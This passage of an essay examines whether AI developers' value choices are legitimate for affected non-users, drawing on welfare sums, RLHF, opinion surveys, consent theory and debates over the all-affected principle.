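If two companies offered these policies at the same price, the user would choose A, and A would outsell B if most users were like her. She would lose only 0.2 by switching to B, while the colleague would gain 4. A would produce more total welfare only if users like her outnumbered non-users like him by more than 20 to 1. Sales figures would show that users prefer A, but not how slight the preference is or how A affects the colleague.

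The sums assume that a point of welfare for the user is worth the same as a point for the colleague. Her choices cannot establish this. If her preferences were 21 times as large, at (63, 21), she would rank the policies in the same order, but A would have the higher total. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to justify adding up welfare with a weight for each person. The theorem supports the weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set them.

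Part of the example holds without the assumption. On any scale for his welfare, the colleague does worse under A than under a system that chose at random. A designer could therefore require that nobody do worse than under random choice, which would rule out A without comparing him with the user. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied several methods to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, the method that maximised total welfare left some of them worse off than random choice would have. Adding a floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and tighter floors lowered it more.

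But all 2,387 had stated their preferences, and a designer can't set a floor for someone whose preferences are unknown. The same difficulty affects a standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and developers pool their judgements to train the model. Wojtowicz et al. show that, under their assumptions, the resulting model has the same average impact as one that answers each query by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice, so nobody outside the pool can be picked. If the labellers judge responses as users would, the colleague's interests affect the model only as far as the labellers care about him.

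The model also assumes that welfare is linear in the chosen features and that those features capture what people care about. But the colleague may mostly want to be told that somebody has asked about him, which neither candour nor protection covers. His score under B could therefore overstate how well B treats him.

### Measuring harm to non-users with money

Economists studying social media have tried to measure losses like the colleague's. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth ran experiments with college students on TikTok and Instagram. They asked how much money students would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have their peers' accounts deactivated along with their own. Real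 payments could depend on the answers, which gave students a reason to be truthful.

On average, users wanted to be paid to leave the platforms while others stayed, so by the usual measure the platforms benefited them. But the average user would also have paid to have everyone leave, including themselves. Students without accounts were willing to pay for others to deactivate theirs, which suggests that other people's use made them worse off.

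The experiment therefore undermines the inference from use to approval, even for users. A student who opens TikTok every day shows that she prefers being on it to being the only one off it, but she may still wish the platform didn't exist. Something similar could happen with AI if, for instance, students feel they must write essays with a chatbot because their classmates do.

The study is indirect evidence about AI. The non-users of TikTok probably suffered mainly from being left out, whereas the colleague suffers from what a chatbot tells someone about him. Money is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a rich student can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same annoyance. Finally, the method works only if people know roughly what is happening to them, since they can't name a sensible price for preventing a profile they have never heard of.

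### What surveys of chatbot non-users found

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 51% never use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don’t people use chatbots?*). The share rises from 34% of adults under 30 to 77% of those aged 65 and over.

Among the non-users, 60% said that lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots. Concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54%, distrust of the chatbots' accuracy for 45%, not knowing how to use them for 29%, and fear of what others would think for 3%. Most non-users (67%) said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to. Another 5% thought it very or extremely likely.

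These answers don't show that non-users reject the developers' value choices. A person with no interest in chatbots may never have thought about their privacy rules, or might approve of them if asked. People who gave concern about personal information as a reason for not using a chatbot were probably thinking mostly of what the company would do with things they typed in. They can avoid that risk by not using a chatbot, but other people can still ask one about them.

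The 51% of adults who don't use chatbots are not necessarily affected non-users, since some of them may live almost untouched by AI. Some of the 49% who do use chatbots have probably also had software score their job applications. Some chatbot non-users do use AI in other forms. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of adults in the same survey said they read AI summaries in search results. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults, or more than a fifth of chatbot non-users, read the summaries but never use a chatbot.

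#### Use without optimism

Among all adults in the survey, 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expect a positive effect, and 31% expect the good and bad to balance out. About two-thirds think AI is advancing too quickly, and roughly seven in ten expect it to make their personal information less secure. About six in ten lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The government is not an obvious alternative, since 67% have little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively.

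Even without a breakdown by use, these totals set limits on how many users can hold each view. If all of the 16% who expect a positive effect on society were chatbot users, they would still be only a third of users, so at least two-thirds of users don't expect AI to do society more good than harm. Even if every non-user lacked confidence in the companies, about one user in six would have to lack it too. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because some non-users presumably trust the companies.

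That question about companies is the closest the survey comes to measuring whether people accept developers' authority, but it isn't a close measure. Someone can doubt that companies will behave responsibly and still think they are entitled to set the rules for their own products.

Differences between groups also show how loosely use and approval are connected. The demographic tables from the Pew Research Center (2026) show that adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, at 66%, and are also the most likely to expect a negative effect on society, at 48%. Men and women use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 50% and 47%, but men are twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect (22% and 11%). Asian adults fit the more intuitive pattern, with both the highest use, at 70%, and the most favourable views. (The survey covered only English speakers in that group.)

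#### Attitudes split by use

In Britain, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it weekly, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. The figures come from the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, which drew mainly on a survey of 3,727 adults in May and June 2025.

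A difference like this produces a coverage gap. If people who had never used AI and weekly users each made up half the population, a poll of weekly users alone would understate the share who see a risk by 15 points. In reality, some people use AI less often than weekly, and the formula would need a separate term for them. The question was also about AI as a whole, so the gap for a particular privacy rule could be quite different.

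The Oxford Internet Institute calls the difference an "experience gap", which suggests that trying AI reassures people. It may, but people who distrust AI are also less likely to try it, and the same poll found that older people were more sceptical. A single survey can't separate these explanations. The difference matters because if experience does reassure people, some of today's non-users would come to accept AI by using it. But receiving a chatbot's answers wouldn't teach them what it is like to be the subject of those answers.

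Later British evidence gives some reason to doubt that familiarity is enough for acceptance. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI: the growing UK pushback*, report on a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults. Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older generations to use AI regularly, but they also thought that its risks exceeded its benefits and were more likely to limit their use. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) adds that the share of adults who see more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52%. That is a small rise over almost three years, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if wider use led to acceptance.

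### Whether staying put is consent

A defender of the developers could argue that affected non-users may consent without saying so. They live in a society full of AI systems, benefit from some of them, and mostly don't object.

John Locke gave the classic version of this argument for states in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Few people expressly agree to be governed, so he held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while they do so. He counted owning land, lodging somewhere for a week, and travelling freely on the highway as such enjoyment.

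Locke's argument fits users better than non-users. A user benefits from the service and can stop using it, as a traveller can leave the country. The colleague gets no service from the chatbot that profiles him. He may benefit from AI indirectly, perhaps because his bank answers letters faster, but it is implausible that this commits him to accepting one company's rule about private individuals.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume attacked the argument that people consent to a state's authority by staying in the country. He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave. If he isn't, his staying does not show consent. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and remains under the captain's command only because he would otherwise have to jump into the sea.

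Hume's objection depends on how hard it is to leave, and there is some evidence about this for AI. King's College London reports that in the June 2026 survey, 70% of UK adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Devlin and colleagues conclude that this raises questions about how people can meaningfully consent to its use.

The figure measures what people believe, and some may be wrong about how hard exposure is to avoid. "Exposure" is also a broad word that could include seeing an AI-written advertisement. Still, people who think they can't avoid something are unlikely to be expressing approval when they don't avoid it.

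The survey found that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, at 29%, followed by a preference for working as they do now, at 22%. Limiting their use reduces these people's exposure as users but gives them little protection as affected non-users. If a woman deletes every chatbot from her phone, an employer can still use one to score her job application, and her former colleagues can still ask one about her.

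Some people who do not limit their use of AI are also unhappy about it. Roar News, a student newspaper at King's College London, printed a comment from a respondent who feared that people could no longer get by without AI: "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". One comment can't show how common the feeling is, but it does show that a daily user can reject AI altogether, much like the students who would have paid for everybody to leave TikTok. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* likewise reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

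Silence can be evidence of agreement. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the group has agreed. The philosopher A. John Simmons used an example like this in the 1970s to work out when silence counts as consent. People must know that someone is asking for their agreement and have reasonable time to object. Objecting must also be fairly easy and must not have very harmful consequences.

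The colleague's case fails at the start, because he doesn't know about the profile or the rule behind it. A job applicant may know that software will score her, but objecting could cost her the job. The members of r/changemyview did not know that they were reading AI-written comments, so their silence during the experiment said nothing about what they would tolerate. Developers could create better conditions. If a company told people when users asked about them and offered an easy way to object, a low rate of objection would be decent evidence that they found its rule at least tolerable. (Telling them might harm some users, such as a woman checking whether a new partner has been violent, so this is not an obvious improvement overall.)

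### Users who care about other people

The user described so far is rather selfish, but real users are often less so. They have friends and former colleagues, and many would be uncomfortable with a chatbot that wrote cruel things about strangers. If their survey answers already reflect concern for others, leaving out affected non-users may do little harm.

The two-policy example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose the user counts her own welfare in full and adds a fraction of the colleague's. Policy A then scores 2.5 minus twice that fraction, and B scores 2.3 plus twice that fraction, so she prefers B if the fraction is more than one twentieth. When users gain little and others lose a lot, a little concern for others is enough to reverse the user's choice.

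But she also has to know what the colleague stands to lose. She can guess that a false accusation would hurt him, but she may not know that he is still losing work because of an old dispute. She may also be asking about him because she distrusts him, and then she will give his interests less weight than usual. The developer can learn from her concern what she thinks would be good for him, but acceptance is his own attitude. A considerate user can be mistaken about it, as people often are about whether their friends would mind being discussed.

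A related objection is that people who use one AI system are often affected non-users of another, as when a job applicant polishes her CV with a chatbot before an employer's software scores it. People who have been in both positions may answer with both in mind, which would bring *U* and *N* closer together.

The people who use AI and the people it affects probably overlap to some extent, but unevenly. The Pew Research Center found that 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults and 23% of people aged 65 and over. A survey of users would therefore underrepresent poorer and older people, even though chatbots can still describe them and screening software can still reject them.

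What a survey shows also depends on which position its questions bring to mind. "Are you satisfied with how this chatbot answers questions about people?" invites someone to answer as the person asking. A survey could ask the same users about the same privacy rule twice, once as the person who wants the profile and once as its subject. If their answers barely changed, the developer would have some reason to think that its user data were a fair guide to what affected non-users accept. If many people approved of a frank profile when they were asking for it but objected when it was about them, the coverage gap could be large even if everyone used the chatbot.

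## The all-affected principle, its grounds and its critics

A survey that leaves out many of the people a decision affects can misrepresent the views of the affected group as a whole. No survey can settle whether leaving them out also wrongs them, because that depends on whether people have a claim to influence decisions that affect them. According to the all-affected principle, they do. Political philosophers have mostly used the principle to work out who should vote on what, so their examples concern towns, borders and elections.

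### From Roman guardians to the boundary problem

Writers usually trace the principle to a maxim of Roman private law, *quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur*. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, translate it as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The emperor Justinian included it in his Code, a sixth-century collection of imperial laws (Fung and Gray put it in the fifth). Under the maxim, guardians who jointly managed a child's affairs could end the arrangement only if all of them agreed. Medieval lawyers later applied the phrase to the church and to kingdoms, and Edward I of England used a version of it in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to Parliament.

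The guardians were a small group who already shared a legal responsibility, so nobody had to work out who belonged to it. The maxim also gave each of them a veto. The modern principle covers many more people, anyone a decision affects, but requires only that they have influence, which can fall well short of a veto.

The best-known wording of the modern principle comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw problems with it. A city's decisions about schools and zoning affect different residents, so he asked whether the electorate should change from one vote to the next. He also asked whether people who pay more tax should have more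 say over taxes. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in US elections because US politics affected them so profoundly. Dahl asked his readers not to dismiss this as absurd, though Robert Goodin, in a paper in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), finds him plainly troubled by it.

In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan called the underlying difficulty the boundary problem. Before a group can decide anything democratically, somebody has to settle who is in the group, and the group can't settle this by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. In Ireland's 1918 election, for example, most seats across the whole island went to a party that wanted independence from Britain, but most seats in the north-east went to unionists. Anyone proposing a referendum on dividing the island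 would have had to choose an electorate, and that choice would probably have decided the result.

Whelan doubted that democratic theory could solve this. He conceded that even a flawless vote depends in part on earlier, undemocratic decisions about who belongs to the community. Goodin finds that unsatisfactory, since it casts doubt on the legitimacy of everything a democracy enacts. The all-affected principle is attractive partly because it seems to solve the problem by deriving the electorate from facts about who has something at stake.

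### How versions of the principle differ

An invented example can show how the versions of the principle differ. The town of Upton is considering diverting a river to irrigate new orchards. Farms downstream in Downton, across a border, depend on the river.

Fung and Gray list six ways in which versions of the principle differ, beginning with who makes the decision. Dahl and Goodin apply the principle to governments. Most of the other contributors to Fung and Gray's collection extend it to companies, charities and voluntary associations, and some to individuals. Every version covers Upton's council, but only the wider ones cover a private landowner who drains the same river.

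Versions also differ over what counts as a decision. A council vote clearly counts, but much harm doesn't result from any single vote. Clarissa Hayward gives the example of rich and poor school districts in the United States. The gap between them results from the combined conduct of school boards, zoning commissions, transit authorities, estate agents and banks, and much of that conduct consists of not doing things they never considered. If the principle covers only explicit decisions, parents in a poor district may have no decision to influence, so Hayward wants it to follow structures of power.

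Influence can take forms other than voting, such as speaking at a council meeting, marching, publishing an article or joining a union. Fung and Gray also include a passive form, in which the law obliges decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people's interests. Under such a law, Downton's farmers would have some influence over Upton without doing anything.

Influence can be equal for everyone whose stake passes some threshold, or it can grow with the stake. Angell and Huseby (2020) apply the second idea to votes in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. If a stake is what entitles people to influence, people without one should have none, a consequence that gets less attention. Jennifer Rubenstein calls this the principle's "exclusive face" and argues that it may mean some international aid organisations should not exist in anything like their present form,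 because the people who run them do not live with the results. Eerik Lagerspetz likewise points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that the principle also excludes people.

The most contested part of the principle is what counts as being affected. On the widest view, any possible effect on any interest is enough. The philosopher Carol Gould, in a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024), sets a much higher bar, giving outsiders a right to provide input when a decision could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, asks whether people who would benefit from a decision have the same claim to a say as people it would harm. If they do, villagers who would gain fishing from Upton's new reservoir have as good a claim as the farmers who would lose their water.

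Finally, people differ in how much they use the principle to do. Some treat it only as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision hurts people who had no influence over it, and the proper remedy might come from another theory. Others use it to guide the design of institutions. The most ambitious use is to justify democracy itself.

So two people can endorse the principle and agree on very little about what it requires. One may think Upton should commission a study of downstream effects before it votes. The other may think Downton's farmers should vote in Upton, with more votes for those who stand to lose more. An objection to the second view may not apply to the first.

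### Why being affected might matter

The most familiar argument is about protecting people's interests. John Stuart Mill gave a version of it in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he argued that people's interests are secure only when they are able, and disposed, to stand up for them. Applied to the all-affected principle, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone's important interests deserve protection.
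2. A decision can damage the interests of people who take no part in making it.
3. Decision-makers tend to neglect people who have no influence over them, either from ignorance or because neglect costs them nothing.
4. Influence gives people a way to supply the missing information and to make neglect costly.
5. So people whose important interests a decision affects should have influence over it.

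The third premise is plausible for Upton. Its councillors may never have seen Downton's farms, and no farmer there can vote them out. Gould adds that decision-makers need to hear from distant people about their needs, rather than only imagine how decisions will affect them.

The fourth premise is weaker, because influence doesn't always protect people's interests. If 1,000 people in Upton want the diversion and all 500 people in Downton oppose it, Downton will lose a joint vote. A treaty that guaranteed a minimum flow of water would protect Downton far better. Anna Stilz presses this objection in a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, pointing to the Navajo, who lack the numbers to defend their interests by voting in the wider American polity. Joseph Carens similarly holds that the important question about immigration is which decisions a state may make, not who takes part in making them.

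A defender can reply that somebody has to enforce rights and decide what "minimum flow" means in a dry year. That seems right, but it makes influence one safeguard among several. The argument supports whichever safeguard protects people best in each case, whether that is a vote or a judge.

#### Self-determination and self-development

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren looks for a firmer connection between democracy and being affected. He starts from the premise that people are moral equals with respect to two goods, self-development and self-determination. Self-development means acquiring the capabilities needed to realise one's potential. Self-determination means governing one's own life, and doing so together with others where lives are entangled.

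Warren's next premise is that nobody secures these goods alone. They depend on food, shelter, education, security and political rights, which in turn depend on what other people and organisations do. Someone with no influence over those conditions is subject to forces she can't control, however free she is in private. Since she is everyone's moral equal, nobody may treat her as a mere instrument of other people's interests. Warren concludes that people have a claim to be included in any collective decision that affects their essential interests in the two goods, and that the claim is stronger the more the decision affects those interests.

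This narrows the principle considerably. A farmer who may lose her land has a claim, but someone who can't get into a new film because the cinema is full does not. Warren also prefers equal votes to votes weighted by stakes, because he thinks most people would see unequal votes as an insult to their equal worth. He would instead let people use other powers, such as protest, lawsuits and advocacy groups, where they have most to lose.

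Stilz appeals to self-determination to argue against the all-affected principle. On her account, a group is self-determining when its members share values and priorities and govern themselves by them. If outsiders who don't share those priorities gain influence because the group's choices affect them, the group loses some control over its own life. For example, Upton might care about orchards in a way that Downton never will.

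Warren answers that the moral units of a democracy are individuals. States and towns matter because they provide the conditions for people's lives, so their members can't claim autonomy at the expense of non-members. Both seem partly right. Stilz's point is convincing when Upton is choosing a festival or a style of architecture, which may irritate the neighbours, but much less so when the choice would end farming in Downton, because the farmers' self-determination is then also at stake.

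Gould proposes two principles. Under the first, people who pursue shared goals in an institution should have equal rights to direct it because they are members, and nobody needs to calculate how much each decision affects each of them. An Upton resident who never eats fruit therefore still gets a full vote on the orchards. The second is the all-affected principle, which she reserves mainly for outsiders who bear the effects. On her view, this principle supplements democracy rather than justifying it.

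#### Non-domination

Sean Gray thinks that focusing on effects misses the real complaint. *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion* describes a case in which the United States plans a law that would let heavy pollution drift into Canada. Canadians seem entitled to some say in the decision. The US government then drops the plan, so no Canadian suffers, but it could revive the law whenever it liked. Gray thinks that something is still wrong, and the effects of a decision can't explain what.

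His explanation is domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, whether or not it ever does. Gray takes democracy to mean people ruling themselves as equals, which they can't do while their basic interests depend on somebody else's goodwill. Dominated people therefore have a democratic claim to be included with enough standing to check the more powerful party, and how much standing that requires depends on the imbalance of power.

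Gray adds a complaint he calls usurpation. A benevolent technocrat might follow every rule and serve her constituents' interests impeccably, and they might well have deferred to her if she had asked. But she acted in their name, without asking, on something that was theirs to decide. Gray holds that only a full and equal say resolves this complaint, whereas lesser protections can sometimes resolve the complaint of domination.

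The argument is persuasive about Upton, whose power over the river worries Downton even in years when the council leaves the river alone. But it changes the principle by basing Downton's claim to a say on its exposure to unchecked power. Gray accepts that his proposal might need a new name and suggests the "All-Considered Principle". The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "arbitrary" power. If a river treaty bound Upton tightly enough, its power would no longer be arbitrary, and the farmers might have no remaining complaint of domination, even though they had never voted on anything in Upton.

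*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* goes further and argues that inequality fully explains what seems wrong when people are affected without a say. Suppose Downton controlled the headwaters of a second river on which Upton depended just as heavily. Each town could then hurt the other, and neither town's residents could vote in the other. It would no longer be obvious that this exclusion wronged anyone, though the towns might still be wise to negotiate.

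### Goodin's circle

All these arguments assume that we can tell whom a decision affects. Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this is difficult, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who the voters are. If "affected" means actually affected, nobody can identify the right electorate until the vote is over.

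Because of this circularity, either choice of electorate can turn out to be wrong. Suppose that in Upton 600 people favour the diversion and 400 oppose it, while all 500 people in Downton oppose it. If only Upton votes, the proposal passes by 600 to 400, the river disappears and Downton's farms fail, so Downton was affected and should have had a vote. If Downton votes too, the proposal fails by 900 to 600 and the river stays where it is, so Downton was not affected and should not have had a vote.

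A natural response is that the decision affects Downton either way, because a vote to leave the river alone spares its farms. The relevant effect is then the difference between the options, rather than the change from how things were before. Goodin also takes this step, replacing actually affected people with possibly affected ones, and it does remove the circularity.

But it is hard to limit which possible decisions count. Someone chose the two options on Upton's ballot. The council might instead have proposed a dam, a tannery that would poison the water, or the sale of the whole river to a city 300 miles away. Leaving these off the ballot was also a decision that affected people. Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. As Gray quotes him, this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". The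 alternative, on Gray's reading of him, is to pay considerable compensation to the people wrongly left out.

Some readers take this as a refutation of the principle. Lagerspetz agrees with Goodin that only the expansive reading is coherent, but concludes that the principle then can't show where one electorate should end and another begin, as people had hoped it would, because it puts everyone in the same electorate.

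The circle shows that actual effects cannot define an electorate, but not that we must count every conceivable possibility. Before anyone votes, Upton can ask a hydrologist what the diversion would do to farms downstream, and the answer won't depend on who later wins. A version of the principle that covered serious and foreseeable effects of the options under discussion would include Downton and leave out most of the world. It would miss people whom an unlisted option might have helped or hurt, though a right to propose options could narrow this gap.

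Somebody would still have to apply such a test. Gould warns of a regress, in which a group must decide who is affected, another group must decide who belongs to the first, and so on. She notes that in practice this can allow existing power relationships to reproduce themselves. If Upton hires the hydrologist, Downton has reason to worry. A court or a joint commission could end the regress, but it would not have been appointed by a vote of the affected. This drawback is Whelan's problem again, and every other way of choosing an electorate shares it.

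Goodin's more recent chapter, in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), relies less on bare possibility. He concludes that electorates have usually been local because closeness was a proxy for interaction. Neighbours tend to deal with each other more often, over a wider range of matters, with deeper consequences and with more certainty. A territorial electorate would have included everyone who interacted in these ways in a country as isolated as Japan was just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived in 1853, but in a connected world it often leaves some of them out.

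Goodin concludes that the right to vote should depend on how people interact rather than on territorial borders. He allows that distant people might get votes only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federal systems divide matters between levels of government. He also wants local bodies to make the decisions they can make effectively. Under these limits, Downton's residents might vote on rivers but not on Upton's parking charges. The proposal is still radical, but it falls far short of giving everyone a vote on everything.

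### Suitors, musicians and a borrowed bus

Robert Nozick attacked the principle with examples in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In one example, four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will significantly affect each of them, and perhaps other people who hope to marry one of the four, but nobody thinks that she and her suitors should vote on whom she marries.

Nozick also describes an orchestra that can earn a good living only while Arturo Toscanini conducts it. If he retires, the musicians must look for other work, but this does not give them a vote on his retirement. In another of his examples, you lend your bus to some people for a year while you are abroad, and they come to depend on it. When you return and ask for it back, their dependence hardly gives them a right to help decide what happens to it.

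Nozick thinks that in each case somebody already has the right to decide, and that the effect on others does not reduce that right. If he is correct, even being greatly affected by a decision does not by itself give someone a right to a say in it.

Raising the threshold doesn't answer his objection, because a version of the principle that covered only very serious effects would still include the suitor and the musicians. A refusal may change a suitor's life more than any law his parliament passes that year, and the musicians may lose their incomes.

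Dahl's wording restricts the principle to governments, which excludes all three cases. But without a justification, the restriction looks like a way to avoid awkward counterexamples. Goodin offers a justification in a later chapter. He argues that the principle determines who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, and that other principles, including one of limited government, determine what those matters are. The choice of a husband isn't a public matter, so the question of who should vote on it doesn't arise.

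This works, but we can't then use the all-affected principle to decide whether something is a public matter, which is what people disagree about in many disputes. If an owner wants to close a factory that employs half a town, one side will compare him to Toscanini and the other to a government.

Warren looks at the interests involved. The suitors badly want to marry the woman, but her interest in choosing her own partner is part of her self-determination, and a vote would let other people impose an essential life choice on her. The purpose of having a say is to protect self-government, so it can't justify overriding hers. The same reasoning covers Toscanini, since the musicians would be voting on whether another man must keep working. It applies less clearly to the bus. Returning a vehicle is not an essential life choice, and if the borrowers had come to need it to reach a hospital, they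 might deserve some say by Warren's own standard. Perhaps they should return it because they promised to, not because they lack a stake.

Gray replies that a woman who refuses a proposal does not dominate the suitor. His hopes are frustrated, but he can still run his own life, and she has no standing power over it. Gray says the same of a person who fails to get a job or a place at an expensive private school. Those examples are more doubtful. An applicant refused by one employer can try elsewhere, but in a town with a single employer, that employer has a good deal of power over how she lives.

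Nozick's cases are also weaker objections if the principle gives affected people some influence rather than a vote. The suitors already had some influence, because they proposed and could make their case. Most people would think that Toscanini ought to give the musicians notice and listen if they ask him to stay for another season. The principle seems ridiculous in these cases mostly because it would give the suitors and musicians a vote. Nozick could agree that a decent conductor would listen and still deny that anyone has a right to be heard, so his cases remain something of an objection even to this weaker version of the principle.

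Nozick refutes the claim that everyone importantly affected by any decision has a right to vote on it. Versions of the principle that survive his objection need to explain which decisions belong to one person alone. Upton's council can't defend its decision as the woman can defend hers, because she is deciding about her own life, while the council is disposing of water that other people's lives depend on.

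### The all-subjected principle

The main rival to the all-affected principle gives a say only to those whom an authority binds or coerces. Its supporters start from the fact that a state, unlike other influences on our lives, tells people what they must do and can punish them if they refuse. If a rival bakery opens next door and ruins a baker, it affects him badly but doesn't order him to do anything.

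The argument, which has roots in Locke and Rousseau, is that free and equal people are not naturally under one another's command, so a state that commands them owes them a justification. The state can't give an adequate one while excluding them from making its commands, so everyone subject to its laws should have a say in them.

The conclusion is attractive in practice because it supports a vote for long-term foreign residents, who must obey the law like everyone else, and roughly matches the electorates we have. It also seems to save us from having to calculate who is affected and by how much. The political philosopher David Miller, whom Gray quotes, adds that people who suffer from a decision often need a remedy other than a place in the demos, the group entitled to govern itself. For instance, Upton could pay Downton for its water.

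Some supporters argue from the concept of democracy instead of democratic ideals. Bowman reports that Vuko Andrić takes this approach and finds problems in every attempt to derive either principle from those ideals. On this view, democracy is self-government, so the people who make the laws must be the people whom the laws govern. This would give the principle a secure but perhaps limited basis, since someone who accepts it can still ask why only democracy matters, and whether the people of Downton are owed a say for some other reason.

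"Subjected" is nearly as hard to define as "affected". It could mean "coerced", but Arash Abizadeh has argued that border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out, so a state is not entitled to set those controls unilaterally. Gray adds that workplaces, universities, churches and families can coerce people too. If we count all these forms of coercion, the all-subjected principle applies almost as widely as the all-affected principle. To count only some, we need the sort of weighing that the all-subjected principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

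Suppose instead that "affected" means bound by law. Goodin points out that states regularly write laws for people who are neither their citizens nor on their territory. They claim the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever the forger is, and many claim a similar right over terrorism and piracy. On a literal reading, foreigners all over the world would be entitled to vote on those laws. A supporter might restrict the principle to people who are routinely subject to a legal system, which restores the familiar electorate, but then has to explain why people who are only occasionally subject to it should have no vote.

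The two principles differ most clearly in Downton. Upton's council takes the farmers' water but does not order them to do anything, and they remain as free under the law as before. The all-subjected principle therefore gives them no say. Warren thinks this makes it a poor guide for a world in which much of what shapes people's lives comes from outside the states that govern them. He also objects that the principle is purely defensive, since it treats democracy as a way to avoid illegitimate rule and overlooks what people can achieve by acting together.

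A supporter can accept that Upton wrongs the farmers but deny that the wrong is undemocratic. Theft also wrongs its victim, and the remedy is to return the property, not to give the victim a vote in the thieves' decisions. This is a good reply if a court could make Upton stop. Without such a court, nobody is obliged to hear the farmers' claim of justice, and the case for giving them some influence over Upton becomes much stronger.

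According to Bowman, Miller now criticises both principles and thinks theorists should ask which boundaries serve democratic values such as political equality and solidarity. This approach would count against merging Upton and Downton if their residents shared too little to trust one another with power, but it leaves open what the farmers may demand in the meantime.

### Whether the principle has a ground

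Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen make a more basic objection in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless* (2021). They ask why being affected by a decision should give someone a right to take part in it. A satisfactory answer has to explain why being affected is itself a reason to include her, not just show that including her would be good for some other reason.

They find three answers in the literature, which appeal to protecting interests, self-government and welfare, and argue that all three fail. They then construct two answers of their own, based on equal relations and fairness, and reject those as well. They conclude that either we should withhold belief in the principle or researchers should keep looking for a justification for it.

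A few simple cases, which are not theirs, show how such answers run into difficulty. Suppose an honest river commissioner would protect Downton's water better than votes in Upton would. The farmers would have just as much at stake, but protection would no longer be a reason to give them a vote, so that reason never rested simply on their being affected. Nozick's suitors govern themselves without any control over a decision that matters enormously to them. Welfare could even be a reason against including more people, if a larger electorate understood the river less well and chose badly for everybody.

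The two newer answers have similar weaknesses. Neighbours whose trees shade each other's gardens affect each other but remain equals. Fairness may require equal treatment for people with equal stakes, but a council would also meet that requirement by listening to none of them.

However, it may be too strict to demand a reason that rests on affectedness alone. A match lights because someone struck it, even though it would not have lit without oxygen. Similarly, a farmer might have a claim to a say because the diversion threatens her land, provided nothing else adequately protects it. Being affected would then be part of the explanation, though not all of it. The right would be weaker than the slogan implies, since it would lapse if somebody provided equally good protection. That weaker right may be all the principle needs in the many real cases where no honest commissioner is available.

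Warren and Gray can also avoid much of the charge, because neither relies on affectedness alone. Warren relies on essential interests in self-determination and self-development, and Gray relies on relations of power. A critic may fairly reply that they have abandoned the principle and kept its name. If the farmers have a claim because Upton has unchecked power over them, it would be clearer to describe the claim in terms of power.

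Laura Valentini gives an example of a claim to influence that seems to rest on the all-affected principle but may not. She was living in Britain as a non-citizen during the Brexit referendum, and could not vote in it although it affected her greatly. As Fung and Gray report, she concludes that she was entitled to some influence because she had contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country, not because the result affected her. On her view, contributors should have a part in deciding how those arrangements change. A person abroad whose investments collapsed after the vote might have been entitled to less influence than she was, even if the result affected them more.

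The principle can survive these criticisms as a warning sign. If a decision badly affects people who had no influence over it, that is a good reason to ask whether someone is dominating them, violating their rights or ignoring their contribution. The principle can serve this purpose even if affectedness isn't a fundamental ground of anything. But being badly affected doesn't establish that people are owed a say, because they may turn out to need compensation or a legal right instead.

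### Who can be affected or subjected

Both principles describe a relation between a decision and somebody, but leave open what kinds of beings can have that relation. The diversion would affect the trout in the river, the willows along its banks, Downton's infants, and people not yet born who would otherwise have farmed there.

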